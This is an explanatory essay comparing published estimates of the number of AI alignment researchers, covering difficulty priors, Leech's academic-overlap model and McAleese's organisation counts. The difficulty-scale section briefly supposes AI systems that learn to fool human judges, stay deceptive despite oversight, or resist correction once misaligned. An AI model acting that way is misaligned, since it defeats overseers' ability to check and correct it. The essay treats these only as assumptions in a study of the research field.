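# How many people work on AI alignment: published estimates and the views of difficulty behind them

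## What a count of alignment researchers has to assume

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. It is part of technical AI safety research, which is machine-learning, mathematical or conceptual work meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. For several years, people in and around this field have tried to count its researchers, with widely different results. One 2025 count found about 600 technical researchers. *PSA*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, claimed in its title that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI.

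The two figures differ because they use different rules for whose work counts, not because most researchers left the field in between. These rules often reflect a view of how hard alignment will be and how much research on today's systems will help with much more capable ones.

### Why people count

Most counts are meant to help decide whether one more person should join the field. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a non-profit that gives career advice, splits the value of extra effort into scale, solvability and neglectedness, which depends on how many people or dollars a problem already receives. People take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals tend to achieve less. A newer chapter, 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, offers the rule of thumb that if two problems are similar in scale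 and one receives ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder. By that rule, a newcomer to a field of 30 people does twenty times as much good as a newcomer to a field of 600, other things being equal.

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the rule a mathematical footing in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Suppose a problem gives way completely once people have spent D units of effort on it, and not at all before. Nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten, so belief spreads evenly over the logarithm of D, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. Seen from the start, the chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem, after z units, is then

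1 / (z × ln(y/x)).

Doubling z halves the chance. If z units of effort have already been spent without success, x drops out and the chance becomes 1 / (z × ln(y/z)), which still has z in the denominator. But z is all the effort ever spent, and a headcount covers only the people working this year, so for a problem that needs to be solved only once, a headcount is only a rough proxy for z.

80,000 Hours also acknowledges that returns may increase when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, and the smallest counts of alignment researchers fall in that range. In the framework, it warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, and it asks readers to judge scale and neglectedness for the same problem. Multiplying the stakes of AI risk as a whole by a neglectedness estimate based on 30 people working on superintelligence would break that rule.

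A narrow count can still be legitimate. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, the work of groups consciously aiming at the problem, and adjusts for indirect effort when it scores solvability. In its example, few institutes study the causes of ageing directly, and most of the progress probably comes from biomedical research at large. Doubling the direct effort achieves less where neighbouring fields have already tried many of the promising approaches. So a person may report 30 alignment researchers and leave out several hundred others, provided they later lower their estimate of what a thirty-first would add to account for the others' help.

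### Whose hours, and spent on what

The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), so two half-time researchers count as one. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, a guide to the United Nations indicator of researchers per million inhabitants, takes the official definition of an FTE from the OECD's Frascati Manual, which divides the hours actually spent on research and development in a period by the hours people conventionally work in that period. The manual defines researchers as professionals who conceive or create new knowledge.

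National agencies collect these data by survey. Someone counting alignment researchers from staff pages has no record of hours and must guess how much of each group's time goes to safety. They must also decide who counts as a researcher. An engineer who applies a known training method so that next month's model refuses dangerous requests is doing safety work, but may create no new knowledge.

Governance work addresses the same risks through law, policy and institutions, and falls outside a count of technical research. Within technical research, it is harder to decide what counts as alignment. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the system's motives, not its competence. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned if it sincerely believed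 the person wanted apples. Teaching it more about fruit makes it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano noted that other definitions are broader and include work such as figuring out what people's values are.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a much looser usage, in which an AI is aligned if it does what we want. Under that usage, anyone who makes a model more reliable at its tasks is working on alignment, and a headcount would include much of the AI industry. The paper traces many disagreements to differences over which kind of AI people hope to align, such as a present-day chatbot or a machine smarter than its makers, rather than which properties they want it to have.

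Researchers have a practical reason to keep studying chatbots. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a common definition that covers an AI's goals, values and behaviours, but notes that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. In practice, current research therefore deals only with behaviour. A strict reader of Christiano could question how much of that research addresses an AI's motives.

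Disputes over headcount mostly concern two kinds of work. Current-model work is safety research on existing systems: training methods, red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), oversight experiments, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network). Foundational work is theory meant to hold at any level of capability, such as agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed agents) and the Alignment Research Center's mathematical programme, which pursues a research bet of Christiano's. Superintelligent alignment means aligning systems much more capable than people, whose work people cannot reliably check. The question of transfer is how much current-model work contributes to superintelligent alignment.

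### Ten levels of difficulty

A difficulty prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns, before seeing decisive evidence, to how hard alignment will be. Cotton-Barratt's model measures difficulty by the amount of effort needed. Sammy Martin's post *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) measures it by the methods needed, which is more useful for deciding whose work to count. Martin expanded a thread by Chris Olah of Anthropic, who had arranged the possibilities on a line from very easy to impossible. Each of Martin's levels is defined by what would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change the overall strategic situation.

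| Level | What would suffice | What the level supposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | Even superhuman models follow the commonsense sense of their instructions |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its output | Diligent feedback covers the edge cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, in which an AI simulates human feedback | Human feedback alone is too thin a signal |
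| 4 | Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not judge unaided | Models learn to fool human judges, and better-than-human feedback on behaviour cures this |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | AIs aligned by earlier methods must help to improve oversight |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability | Deception survives even perfect feedback on behaviour |
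| 7 | Experiments on potentially catastrophic systems | Models defeat oversight, but people can still contain and study them |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Dangerous behaviour appears too fast, or too late, for safe experiments |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning | Deep learning resists alignment whatever one changes about it |
| 10 | Nothing | Aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle |

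At levels 1 to 3, judging a model by its behaviour works. The remaining dangers are misuse, carelessness and competitive pressure, and Martin would put more resources into addressing those. From level 4, a model may behave well because it has learned what its judges reward. Scalable oversight, interpretability and using AI to help with alignment research then matter most, along with governance that gives the leading projects time to use them.

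Between levels 7 and 8, capabilities leap ahead and earlier alignment methods stop working, which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the sharp left turn. Theory matters at level 8, and a replacement for deep learning matters at level 9. Even here, Martin wants robust testing and interpretability work on current leading systems, to show that the pessimists are right and build support for stopping.

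The numbers on the scale are only ranks, so an average of someone's levels would not measure difficulty. Martin suspects large jumps between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8, and offers the order as a personal attempt, open to correction.

The scale does explain well why people disagree about which alignment research is "real". A method too weak for the true level of difficulty still makes a system look aligned for a while, and often makes it more useful and easier to sell. People who think the true level is high therefore see those improving the method as speeding up AI and hiding its faults. Martin describes the resulting attitude as "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities." If people counting researchers used this attitude to decide whom to include, each could draw the line at the level they expect alignment to require.

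A follow-up post, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), sketches four difficulty priors and the research that each favours:

- The first, which it associates with many AI companies, puts most of the probability on the low levels and keeps some for extreme difficulty. Its holder would deal with the likeliest problems first and then move up.
- A flatter curve, typical of many evaluation and safety organisations, favours the middle levels and sees less reason to add people to RLHF, where investment is already heavy.
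- The curve of many who advocate a pause in AI development sits far to the right. On this view medium-level methods may not scale, and better RLHF may do net harm.
- The last has two peaks, one low and one high. Its holder might support both near-term methods and theory for the very hard cases.

These curves are illustrations and are not based on a survey. Still, the two-peaked prior shows why a label such as "optimist" or "pessimist" predicts so little about whose work a person will count as alignment research.

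The scale's levels partly reflect whether fixes found on weaker systems also work on stronger ones. At levels 6 and 7, they do. At levels 8 to 10, according to the follow-up, weaker systems are no longer useful models of stronger ones. A laboratory may fix deception in every system up to human level and then find that the fix fails on the next one. It may also get only one chance, because a misaligned system at that level could resist correction.

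Someone who uses the scale as written therefore accepts low transfer along with high difficulty, though a problem can have one without the other. Solving a problem may take enormous effort even if experiments on present models help at every step. Cotton-Barratt also raises the possibility, for research questions in general, that most parts of a problem look easy while one part holds nearly all the difficulty. Progress on the other parts then helps very little.

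### A weighted headcount

A formula can hold these two beliefs apart. None of the published estimates uses it; it serves here only as a device for comparing them. 80,000 Hours does mention a weighted measure of effort as an alternative to counting direct effort alone. Let the effective headcount be

E = Σᵢ nᵢ × Σ_d P(d) × w(i, d).

Here nᵢ is the number of FTE doing work of kind i, P(d) is the probability that alignment has difficulty level d, and w(i, d) is the share of work i that helps at that level. The formula multiplies each nᵢ by the probability-weighted average of w(i, d) across difficulty levels, then adds up the results. A plain headcount gives each kind of work a weight of 0 or 1 that is the same at every level, so P(d) does not affect the total. Any beliefs the counter has about difficulty are then hidden in the choice of 0 or 1.

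Suppose a field has 570 FTE on current-model work and 30 on foundational work, and reduce the difficulty scale to two cases. If alignment is easy, all the current-model work helps (weight 1) and a fifth of the foundational work does (0.2). If it is hard, as at levels 8 and 9, a twentieth of the current-model work helps (0.05) and all the foundational work does (1). The last column shows the result if current-model work has a weight of 0 in the hard case.

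| P(hard) | From current-model work | From foundational work | E | E with zero transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 515.9 | 8.4 | 524 | 521 |
| 0.5 | 299.3 | 18.0 | 317 | 303 |
| 0.9 | 82.7 | 27.6 | 110 | 85 |
| 1.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 58.5 | 30 |

The total falls to the 30 foundational researchers only if someone is certain that alignment is hard and assumes that no current-model work transfers. Someone who gives hard alignment a 90% chance still arrives at about 110 effective researchers. If they assume no transfer, the total is 85, and two-thirds of that comes from the 10% chance that alignment is easy. Even for someone certain that alignment is hard, the total is sensitive to small amounts of transfer, because if just over 5% of current-model work carries over, it contributes as much as all the foundational work.

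One also can't infer a person's view of difficulty from E. Someone certain that alignment is hard who thinks half of current-model work would carry over gets 315, while someone evenly split on whether it is hard who expects a twentieth to carry over gets 317. Someone counting researchers may also set a weight to 0 because they reserve the word "alignment" for superhuman systems, even if they think highly of the work left out.

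At level 10 every weight is 0, so the effective headcount is zero however many people the field employs. To represent views on which insufficient methods do harm, the count has to allow negative weights, so a weight can no longer be defined as the share of work that helps. Even a small negative weight has a large effect because it applies to the larger group. If hard alignment is certain and current-model researchers have a weight of -0.05, the 570 of them cancel out 28.5 of the 30 foundational researchers, leaving an effective headcount of 1.5.

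## Gavin Leech's 2020 estimate, which counts academics working on related problems

Gavin Leech's July 2020 estimate is the published one that comes closest to a weighted headcount. Leech, then a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that earlier counts had missed a large group of academics whose research will help make advanced AI safe, though they don't call it AI safety and may never have thought about AI catastrophe. He estimated that their contribution was of at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field's. He was confident that it was notable, but not at all confident in the particular numbers.

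Leech objected to figures that had once helped persuade him to work on the problem. In 2017, 80,000 Hours had written that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe. In 2018, Seb Farquhar put the field's spending at $9.09 million, with a footnote excluding people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency "for other reasons". If two groups wrote the same paper on how to inspect a neural network, Farquhar would have counted only the budget of the group that had advanced AI in mind. Leech counted work regardless of motive if it helps solve the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.

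### Dozens of specialists, tens of thousands of academics

Leech used "EA safety", after the effective altruism movement, to mean explicit safety work by independent researchers and at places such as MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Perhaps a third of this work took place at universities, and he counted that third as EA safety rather than academic work to avoid counting it twice.

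Leech had only overlapping lists from which to estimate the size of the dedicated field. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, and to his knowledge 37 of them worked on the subject full-time. A review of the 2019 literature by the pseudonymous writer Larks covered about 110 AI researchers. A Google group run by 80,000 Hours had 400 members, nearly all junior, and Issa Rice's database AI Watch listed 778 people, many of them inactive or working on other risks.

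For comparison, Leech estimated that roughly 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. He left out other disciplines and all of industry, which he estimated produced about a tenth as many AI research papers as academia. These omissions were consistent with his aim of finding a lower bound.

Leech gave robustness and transparency as examples of academic work that helps with alignment. A system that breaks when its input is noisy is both less capable and less safe, so people who want better products work on robustness anyway. Transparency gives people more direct access to what a trained system has learned. It was an academic fad in 2020 and a core mechanism in 6 of the 11 live proposals for aligning AGI that the researcher Evan Hubinger had summarised. Leech also pointed to older academic ideas that alignment researchers had taken up, such as inverse reinforcement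 learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Stanford's Center for AI Safety worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment.

Leech based the argument on what he called the mid-term safety hypothesis, which has a weak and a very weak form. The weak form holds that "at least some work on current systems will transfer to AGI alignment". The very weak form does not require direct technical transfer, since work on current systems might also help by producing AIs that assist with alignment, building up the field, or convincing sceptics that there is a problem. Leech found Victoria Krakovna's list useful for convincing sceptics because it collects real cases of systems that followed their instructions literally but not as intended.

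Leech guessed from public statements and choices of work that eight researchers, including Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, had a lot of confidence in the weak form. He also cited MIRI, which had announced that about half its research would go to a machine-learning agenda. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the comments that its researchers had mostly found the agenda's problems too intractable to focus on, and Leech flagged the error in his text.

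### The filter

To get from 90,000 or so academics to the number who matter, Leech needed the share of academic AI work that is relevant to long-term safety, which he called SR. He built it from four other shares:

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
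- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

Academic work can reach long-term safety by two routes. Some of it is short-term safety work from the start, a share S of the whole, and a fraction SL of that carries over. The rest begins as capabilities work, a share C. A fraction CS of this doubles as short-term safety, and a fraction SL of what remains carries over as well. Adding the routes gives

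SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

SL appears in both terms, so the formula simplifies to SR = SL × (S + C × CS), and the estimate is directly proportional to SL. The terms in brackets describe what academics do today, and SL is how much of that work will matter later. The formula assumes that robustness work done to improve a product carries over at the same rate as work done for safety, and that capabilities research helps in no other way.

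Leech then cut the result by a further 80%, supposing for the sake of argument that adjacent academic work achieves a fifth as much as the same amount of explicit work on AGI. He thought this discount very high, but made it as a concession to colleagues who complained of academia's paperwork and its pressure to publish fast and conform. He gave academia no credit for its senior researchers, government funding or influence on policy.

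Leech put his own guesses into an online calculator for uncertain quantities and asked readers to replace them with their own. The values below are illustrative, not Leech's. With 90,000 academics, C at 0.85, and S and CS both at 0.05, the bracket comes to 0.0925, which gives 8,325 people whose work bears on short-term safety. If SL is 0.1, about 830 of them also help with long-term safety, and the discount reduces these to the equivalent of about 166 explicit researchers.

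| SL | Relevant academics | After the 80% discount | As a multiple of the 37 full-timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,665 | 333 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 832 | 166 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 416 | 83 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 83 | 17 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leech's discounted total depends much more on SL than on the size of academia. Raising the number of academics from his low figure of 84,000 to his high figure of 103,000 increases the total from 155 to 191, while raising SL from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies it by ten. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours adapted the method and got a mean of 580 technical FTE, with a 90% interval from 125 to 1,848.

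The weak hypothesis, that there is "at least some" transfer, is true at both 0.01 and 0.2, and rules out only the last row of the table. A reader can therefore accept everything Leech wrote about transparency and robustness and still conclude that academia adds less than the 37 full-timers do.

One commenter objected to counting the capabilities route at all, arguing that nearly all explicit safety work speeds up safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream AI research is neutral or does the reverse. With the illustrative values, the capabilities route supplies 46% of the total, and removing it lowers the total from 166 to 90. Anyone who thinks such research does net harm would need a negative weight here too.

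### Where the view of difficulty comes in

Leech listed the beliefs on which his model depends. The first are the probability of "prosaic" AGI, which arrives by scaling up existing black-box methods, and whether such a system can be aligned. Next is the probability the reader gives to agent foundations being the only way to promote real alignment. Estimating that is nearly the same as judging where alignment sits on Martin's scale, since theory of this kind becomes indispensable only at the upper levels.

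The pessimistic answer is that short-term and long-term safety are two separate classes of problem, and that work on one has a negligible effect on the other. If so, he said, a smooth discount is the wrong idea and mainstream work has close to zero relevance.

It is easy to write this into the model, though Leech did not. Let p be the probability that only agent foundations works, and let s be the overlap if other approaches work too. Then SL is roughly (1 − p) × s. With s at 0.2, someone who puts p at 50% gets an SL of 0.1 and the equivalent of 166 researchers; someone who puts it at 95% gets 0.01 and 17. These two people agree about what every academic is doing. (The zero is approximate, because a few academics do work on the foundations of agency, and Leech listed some of their results.)

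As with the effective headcount, different beliefs can produce the same total. Someone who thinks p is zero and s is 0.01, perhaps because they expect AGI to look nothing like current systems, would also get 17. SL serves the same purpose as the weights in the effective headcount formula, but is already averaged over the levels of difficulty.

A single SL also treats every academic field alike. Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) gave ten existing fields scores out of 10 for how much contributions to them help prevent AI from posing a risk on the scale of human extinction. Interpretability and accountability in machine learning got 8, fairness 6, agent foundations 3, and robustness to unfamiliar conditions 1. Critch called the scores entirely subjective. They also concern a broader goal than alignment, since about half his reason for writing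 was a worry that aligning one AI with one person would not be enough.

Still, Critch's scores differ from the usual view of which work is serious. Robustness, Leech's standard example of overlap, ties for last, partly because companies have strong commercial reasons to work on it themselves. Agent foundations scores highest for teaching people how to think about the risk but low for direct help, because Critch thought its results could be misused and wanted them applied to areas like fairness and accountability. He thought much of the useful work was in fields that a strict count of alignment researchers would leave out.

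### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions, and thought it more likely that academic work should be discounted further. He thought that alignment probably requires really focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems. He suggested judging contributions directly instead of applying a discount. He guessed that explicit safety work made up about 70% of the total, weighted by value, which implied a discount much bigger than 80%.

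How much larger the discount must be depends on the headcounts. If explicit work supplies 70% of the value, academics supply 30%, or three-sevenths as much. Leech claimed roughly that the two sides are equal at an 80% discount. If so, each academic's work must be worth 8.6% of an explicit researcher's instead of 20%, a discount of about 91%. With the illustrative 830 relevant academics and the 94 Forum authors, the academics together must equal 40 explicit researchers, which takes a discount of 95%. With the 37 full-timers instead of the 94 authors, they must equal 16, which takes a discount of 98%.

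But the discount and SL appear only as a product, so leaving the discount at 80% and lowering SL from 0.1 to about 0.024 (or 0.01 with the smaller group) would also give Shlegeris's 70%. We therefore can't tell from his figure whether academics study the wrong things or study the right things with the wrong aim. Leech's own post is unclear on this. He said he was relying on the overlap shares to cover the effect of actually trying to solve the problem, and admitted that this might not be apt.

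A count that ignores academia would still be too low, because the 70% figure means that 30% of the total effort comes from outside the dedicated field.

Shlegeris also argued that Leech's evidence fits badly with the claim that the two sides contribute about equally. Leech had collected nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, then remarked that two pieces of explicit work in Larks's review of 2019 seemed more significant than any of them. Leech replied that he had only happened across the nine, and that someone with his shallow knowledge of AI being able to find that many suggested there were many more. This is a fair reply about the number of contributions, but it doesn't address the comparison of quality.

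Leech conceded the main point. He wrote that he had used headcounts because they were easy and that value weights were clearly better, and he asked whether Shlegeris knew of any reviews of alignment contributions that would supply them. He agreed that splitting the control problem into parts would help show where indirect work is least useful, but said the model already had enough free parameters to make him nervous. In a later review of his own post, he concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and asked for any proxy for productivity on the real problem.

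The other commenters mostly shared the doubt about motive. Vojta Kovařík wondered how much less useful research becomes when its author has never heard of extinction risk from AI, and would not have been too surprised by any answer from 10% to 98%. He concluded that if the answer is near the high end, persuading academics to care about the right problem would bring huge gains.

Another commenter objected to headcounts in general, because adding people together assumes that their work is interchangeable. Two methods of supervising an AI may be substitutes, in which case a shortage of people in one does no harm. Alignment and robustness are more like complements, so a thousand people working on robustness do not make up for a lack of people working on alignment. Leech said he hadn't meant to deny the need for direct work.

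Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted the central point but noted that most problems get help from neighbouring fields, so the finding should lower AI safety's ranking only if its neighbours help more than usual. Someone else made the same argument using animal welfare, which nobody would call crowded just because many academics study animals. Leech thought the absolute number still mattered because people planning the field need to know whether thousands of newcomers are on the way. He did not think his estimate changed the case for working on AI safety, which was still tiny compared with the investment in capabilities.

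### Counting papers

Later counts of publications provide a check on the bracket in Leech's formula. The largest is from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) found about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the period to 2019–2024, for which ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with an American author. These are 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

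ETO deliberately used a broad definition for these totals, counting research focused on making deployed AI systems do their jobs with few harmful side effects, including work on bias, explainability and testing. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and the team then wrote rules, many based on keywords, to imitate those judgements. They used the output to train a classifier, which they ran on every English-language AI article in their collection. ETO warns that readers concerned with longer-term risk may have a different body of research in mind. The definition is also less likely to include papers whose main contribution is abstract, such as reframing a problem, as is the case for a good deal of foundational work. So although ETO's count is far larger than Leech's, it may still miss some researchers considered essential by people who use the strictest definitions.

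By ETO's measure, about 2% of AI research from 2018 to 2023 was on safety. That is a share of papers rather than people, but using it for S instead of the illustrative 5% lowers the discounted total from 166 to about 112.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers at the conferences it covers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Leech had expected academic safety research to grow until it dwarfed the explicit kind, and the volume of papers has moved in the direction he expected. But with the other illustrative values fixed, raising S from 0.5% to 6.4% increases the discounted total only from about 85 to about 192, because much of the total comes through the capabilities route, which S does not affect. Paper counts also provide no information about SL.

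Counting authors comes closer to a headcount. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) started from 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of those papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords. The author total includes everyone on the ethics side, and it counts a student who helped with one paper the same as someone who has worked on the subject for ten years, so it is far from an FTE count.

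Leech's decision to leave out industry looks worse in hindsight. A commenter who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics told him that companies everywhere were struggling with robustness and had strong commercial reasons to fix it, and Leech came to expect that industry would contribute more than academia. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers on generative AI from a group of universities and a group of companies between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities published 438 papers on safety and reliability and the companies 255. The companies' share of the total, about 37%, is well over the tenth that Leech had allowed for commercial AI research as a whole. Safety and reliability also made up 20% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 14% of the universities'.

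## Stephen McAleese's lists of organisations, 2022 and 2025

Leech started with all of academic AI and filtered it down. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese (2022) instead started with organisations known for working on AI safety and added up their staff. The figure of about 600 technical researchers in 2025 comes from a second list he compiled in much the same way.

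### 277 people in 2022

McAleese used "AI safety" and "AI alignment" to mean the same thing: work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. This definition excluded work on AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. He counted engineers and analysts as researchers along with scientists, and measured their number in full-time equivalents (FTE). He put governance, policy and studies of the field itself, such as his own post, in a separate non-technical list.

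For each organisation, McAleese first looked for a web page naming its researchers. If he found none, he asked someone who worked there, counted the distinct authors of its safety publications, or used LinkedIn's figures, in descending order of reliability. He then gave a best guess and a 95% interval. The best guesses for technical research add up to 277, with a range of 99 to 558, and he rounded the total to 300.

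That range is wider than his intervals imply, because he got its ends by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. This assumes that he overestimated every group or underestimated every group. If his errors at different organisations were unrelated, the range would be roughly 200 to 375. Some errors are surely related, though, because the same rule about whom to include affects every row.

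The largest row in 2022 was "Other", with 80 people, or 29% of the technical total. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 55. For the "Other" row, McAleese at first counted authors on the Alignment Forum, until a commenter pointed out that most of the prominent ones already appeared under their employers. He then looked up each author from about six months of posts and kept those who did not work at any listed organisation. The 80 included independent researchers such as John Wentworth, graduate students, and participants in training programmes such as SERI MATS.

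The non-technical list came to 86 people, with a range of 41 to 203, after revisions prompted by comments. One reader argued that about 55 was more accurate, because places such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology employ many people whose work has little to do with existential risk. McAleese removed two organisations that had no full-time researchers and lowered the estimates for several others, but left the Georgetown centre at 10.

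He also collected earlier estimates of the number of people working on technical safety:

| Year | Estimate | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 30 | A 2022 Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, looking back |
| 2020 | About 50 | A Vox article |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 | A presentation |
| 2022 | About 100 | Todd's thread, which supposed ten groups of ten |
| 2022 | About 150 | A LessWrong post |
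| 2022 | 100 to 200 | An Effective Altruism Forum post |

The table's entries come from different people using different methods, so the rising numbers may not show steady growth. Todd told McAleese that he had written his thread off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. Todd had since settled on 300 technical researchers, though he thought this was more likely too high than too low. A commenter on the estimate of 100 to 200 guessed 600, using a looser test that counted anyone working seriously on at least one alignment project. The person who made the lower estimate replied that he had been thinking of full-time equivalents (FTEs).

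Much of the difference between McAleese's total and the others comes from the "Other" row. Without it, his count is 197, which is inside the range of the Effective Altruism Forum post. His combined total of 363 was also close to an 80,000 Hours estimate of 300 for all work on existential risk from AI, but this is weak confirmation because that estimate relied on the AI Watch database, which had gaps. One reader who checked the database found that it lacked several mentors from SERI MATS and, as far as the reader could tell, all of Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center.

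### 604 people in 2025

McAleese's update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), lists 70 technical organisations. The 67 still active had an estimated 604 full-time equivalents (FTE). He estimated another 500 FTE at 49 non-technical organisations. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's publications, and called each final figure an intuitive guess. Unlike in 2022, he gave no intervals around his estimates.

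A correction shows how rough the guesses are. A reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. McAleese acknowledged the mistake and promised to remove the duplicate. The corrected table lists Apart once, with 30 FTE, and the total for the field fell from 620 to 604.

Each organisation has a single category. Added up, the active rows give:

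| Category | FTE | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each) |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29) |
| Evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 100 | The UK's AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) |
| Safety of large language models (LLMs) | 82 | OpenAI (15) |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | David Krueger's group (15) |
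| AI security | 21 | Realm Labs and Palisade Research (6 each) |
| AI control, which tries to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned | 11 | Redwood Research (10) |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | Vincent Conitzer's group (8) |
| Interdisciplinary | 10 | PIBBSS and ACS (5 each) |
| Agent foundations | 8 | Dovetail Research (5) |
| Seven smaller categories | 20 | Epoch AI (5) |

McAleese's post lists miscellaneous research, LLM safety and interpretability as the top three categories, but evaluations has more FTEs than LLM safety. The categories are also coarse. The post counts all 40 of Anthropic's people as interpretability researchers, whatever each of them does, and they make up a third of that category. The miscellaneous group is mostly experimental work on topics such as scalable oversight and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules).

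McAleese recorded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 10 researchers as having stopped technical research in 2024, and put the institute in the non-technical list as an advocacy group with 5 FTE. If the 10 had still been doing technical research, agent foundations would have had 18 FTE.

The total more than doubled in three years. Matching the two lists row by row shows where the increase came from:

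| | FTE in 2022 | FTE in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 groups named in both years | 167 | 223 |
| 4 groups that had closed or dropped off the list | 30 | 0 |
| "Other" | 80 | No such row |
| Groups first listed in 2025 but founded by 2022 | Not listed | 143 |
| Groups first listed in 2025 and founded later | Not listed | 238 |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

The 238 FTE at younger organisations are ordinary growth, and over half of them work at the AI Security Institute, METR, Goodfire and Apollo Research. But the 143 FTE are at groups that, by McAleese's own dates, already existed when he made the first list. One of these is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which now has 20 FTE. Leech had given it as an example of overlooked academic work, and it appears only on McAleese's second list.

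Dropping the "Other" category lowers the 2025 total. The 2025 list has rows for a few individuals, such as Steven Byrnes, but no row for the other independent researchers and students in that category, which made up 29% of the earlier count. Adding back all 80 people would raise the total to 684, minus any now counted under MATS or another listed group. McAleese told a commenter that he might restore the category.

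The non-technical total grew even faster, from 86 to about 500, again partly because McAleese counted more broadly. His estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge rose from 4 FTE to 25. Someone who works there told him that perhaps a quarter of the 25, or about 6, did work relevant to the governance of transformative AI, since the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety and might have guessed too high.

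### The growth rate and the missing researchers

Curves fitted to the 2025 data show the number of technical organisations growing by 24% a year and technical FTE by 21%. One commenter compared this with capabilities research, which seemed to be growing at 30 to 40%, and concluded that safety was falling behind.

The estimate of 21% annual growth is probably too low. McAleese knew when each organisation was founded and its present size, but not its size in between. In 2022 he assumed that every group started with one person and grew linearly. In 2025 he gave every group its present staff from the day it opened, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early totals and lowers the growth rate. The two published totals, 277 and 604, imply growth of 30% a year, but that is too high if the first list missed groups that already existed. These figures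 therefore don't settle how the field's growth compares with that of capabilities.

A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people had then been doing what he would call research on existential risk from AI, whereas the model showed about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Applying McAleese's earlier straight-line assumption to the 2025 table gives about 25, which fits the commenter's estimate.

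Another reader argued from the same history that the current list was probably missing many people. McAleese's 2022 model showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 model showed more than 100 for that same year, which suggested that he kept discovering people who had been in the field all along. The reader thought past revisions suggested an undercount of 50 to 100%, which would put the 2025 field at roughly 900 to 1,200 people.

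McAleese answered that he had added organisations and changed the growth assumption. The new growth assumption explains nearly all of the difference between the two estimates for 2016. With straight-line growth applied to both tables, the 2022 one gives about 31 researchers for that year and the 2025 one about 34.

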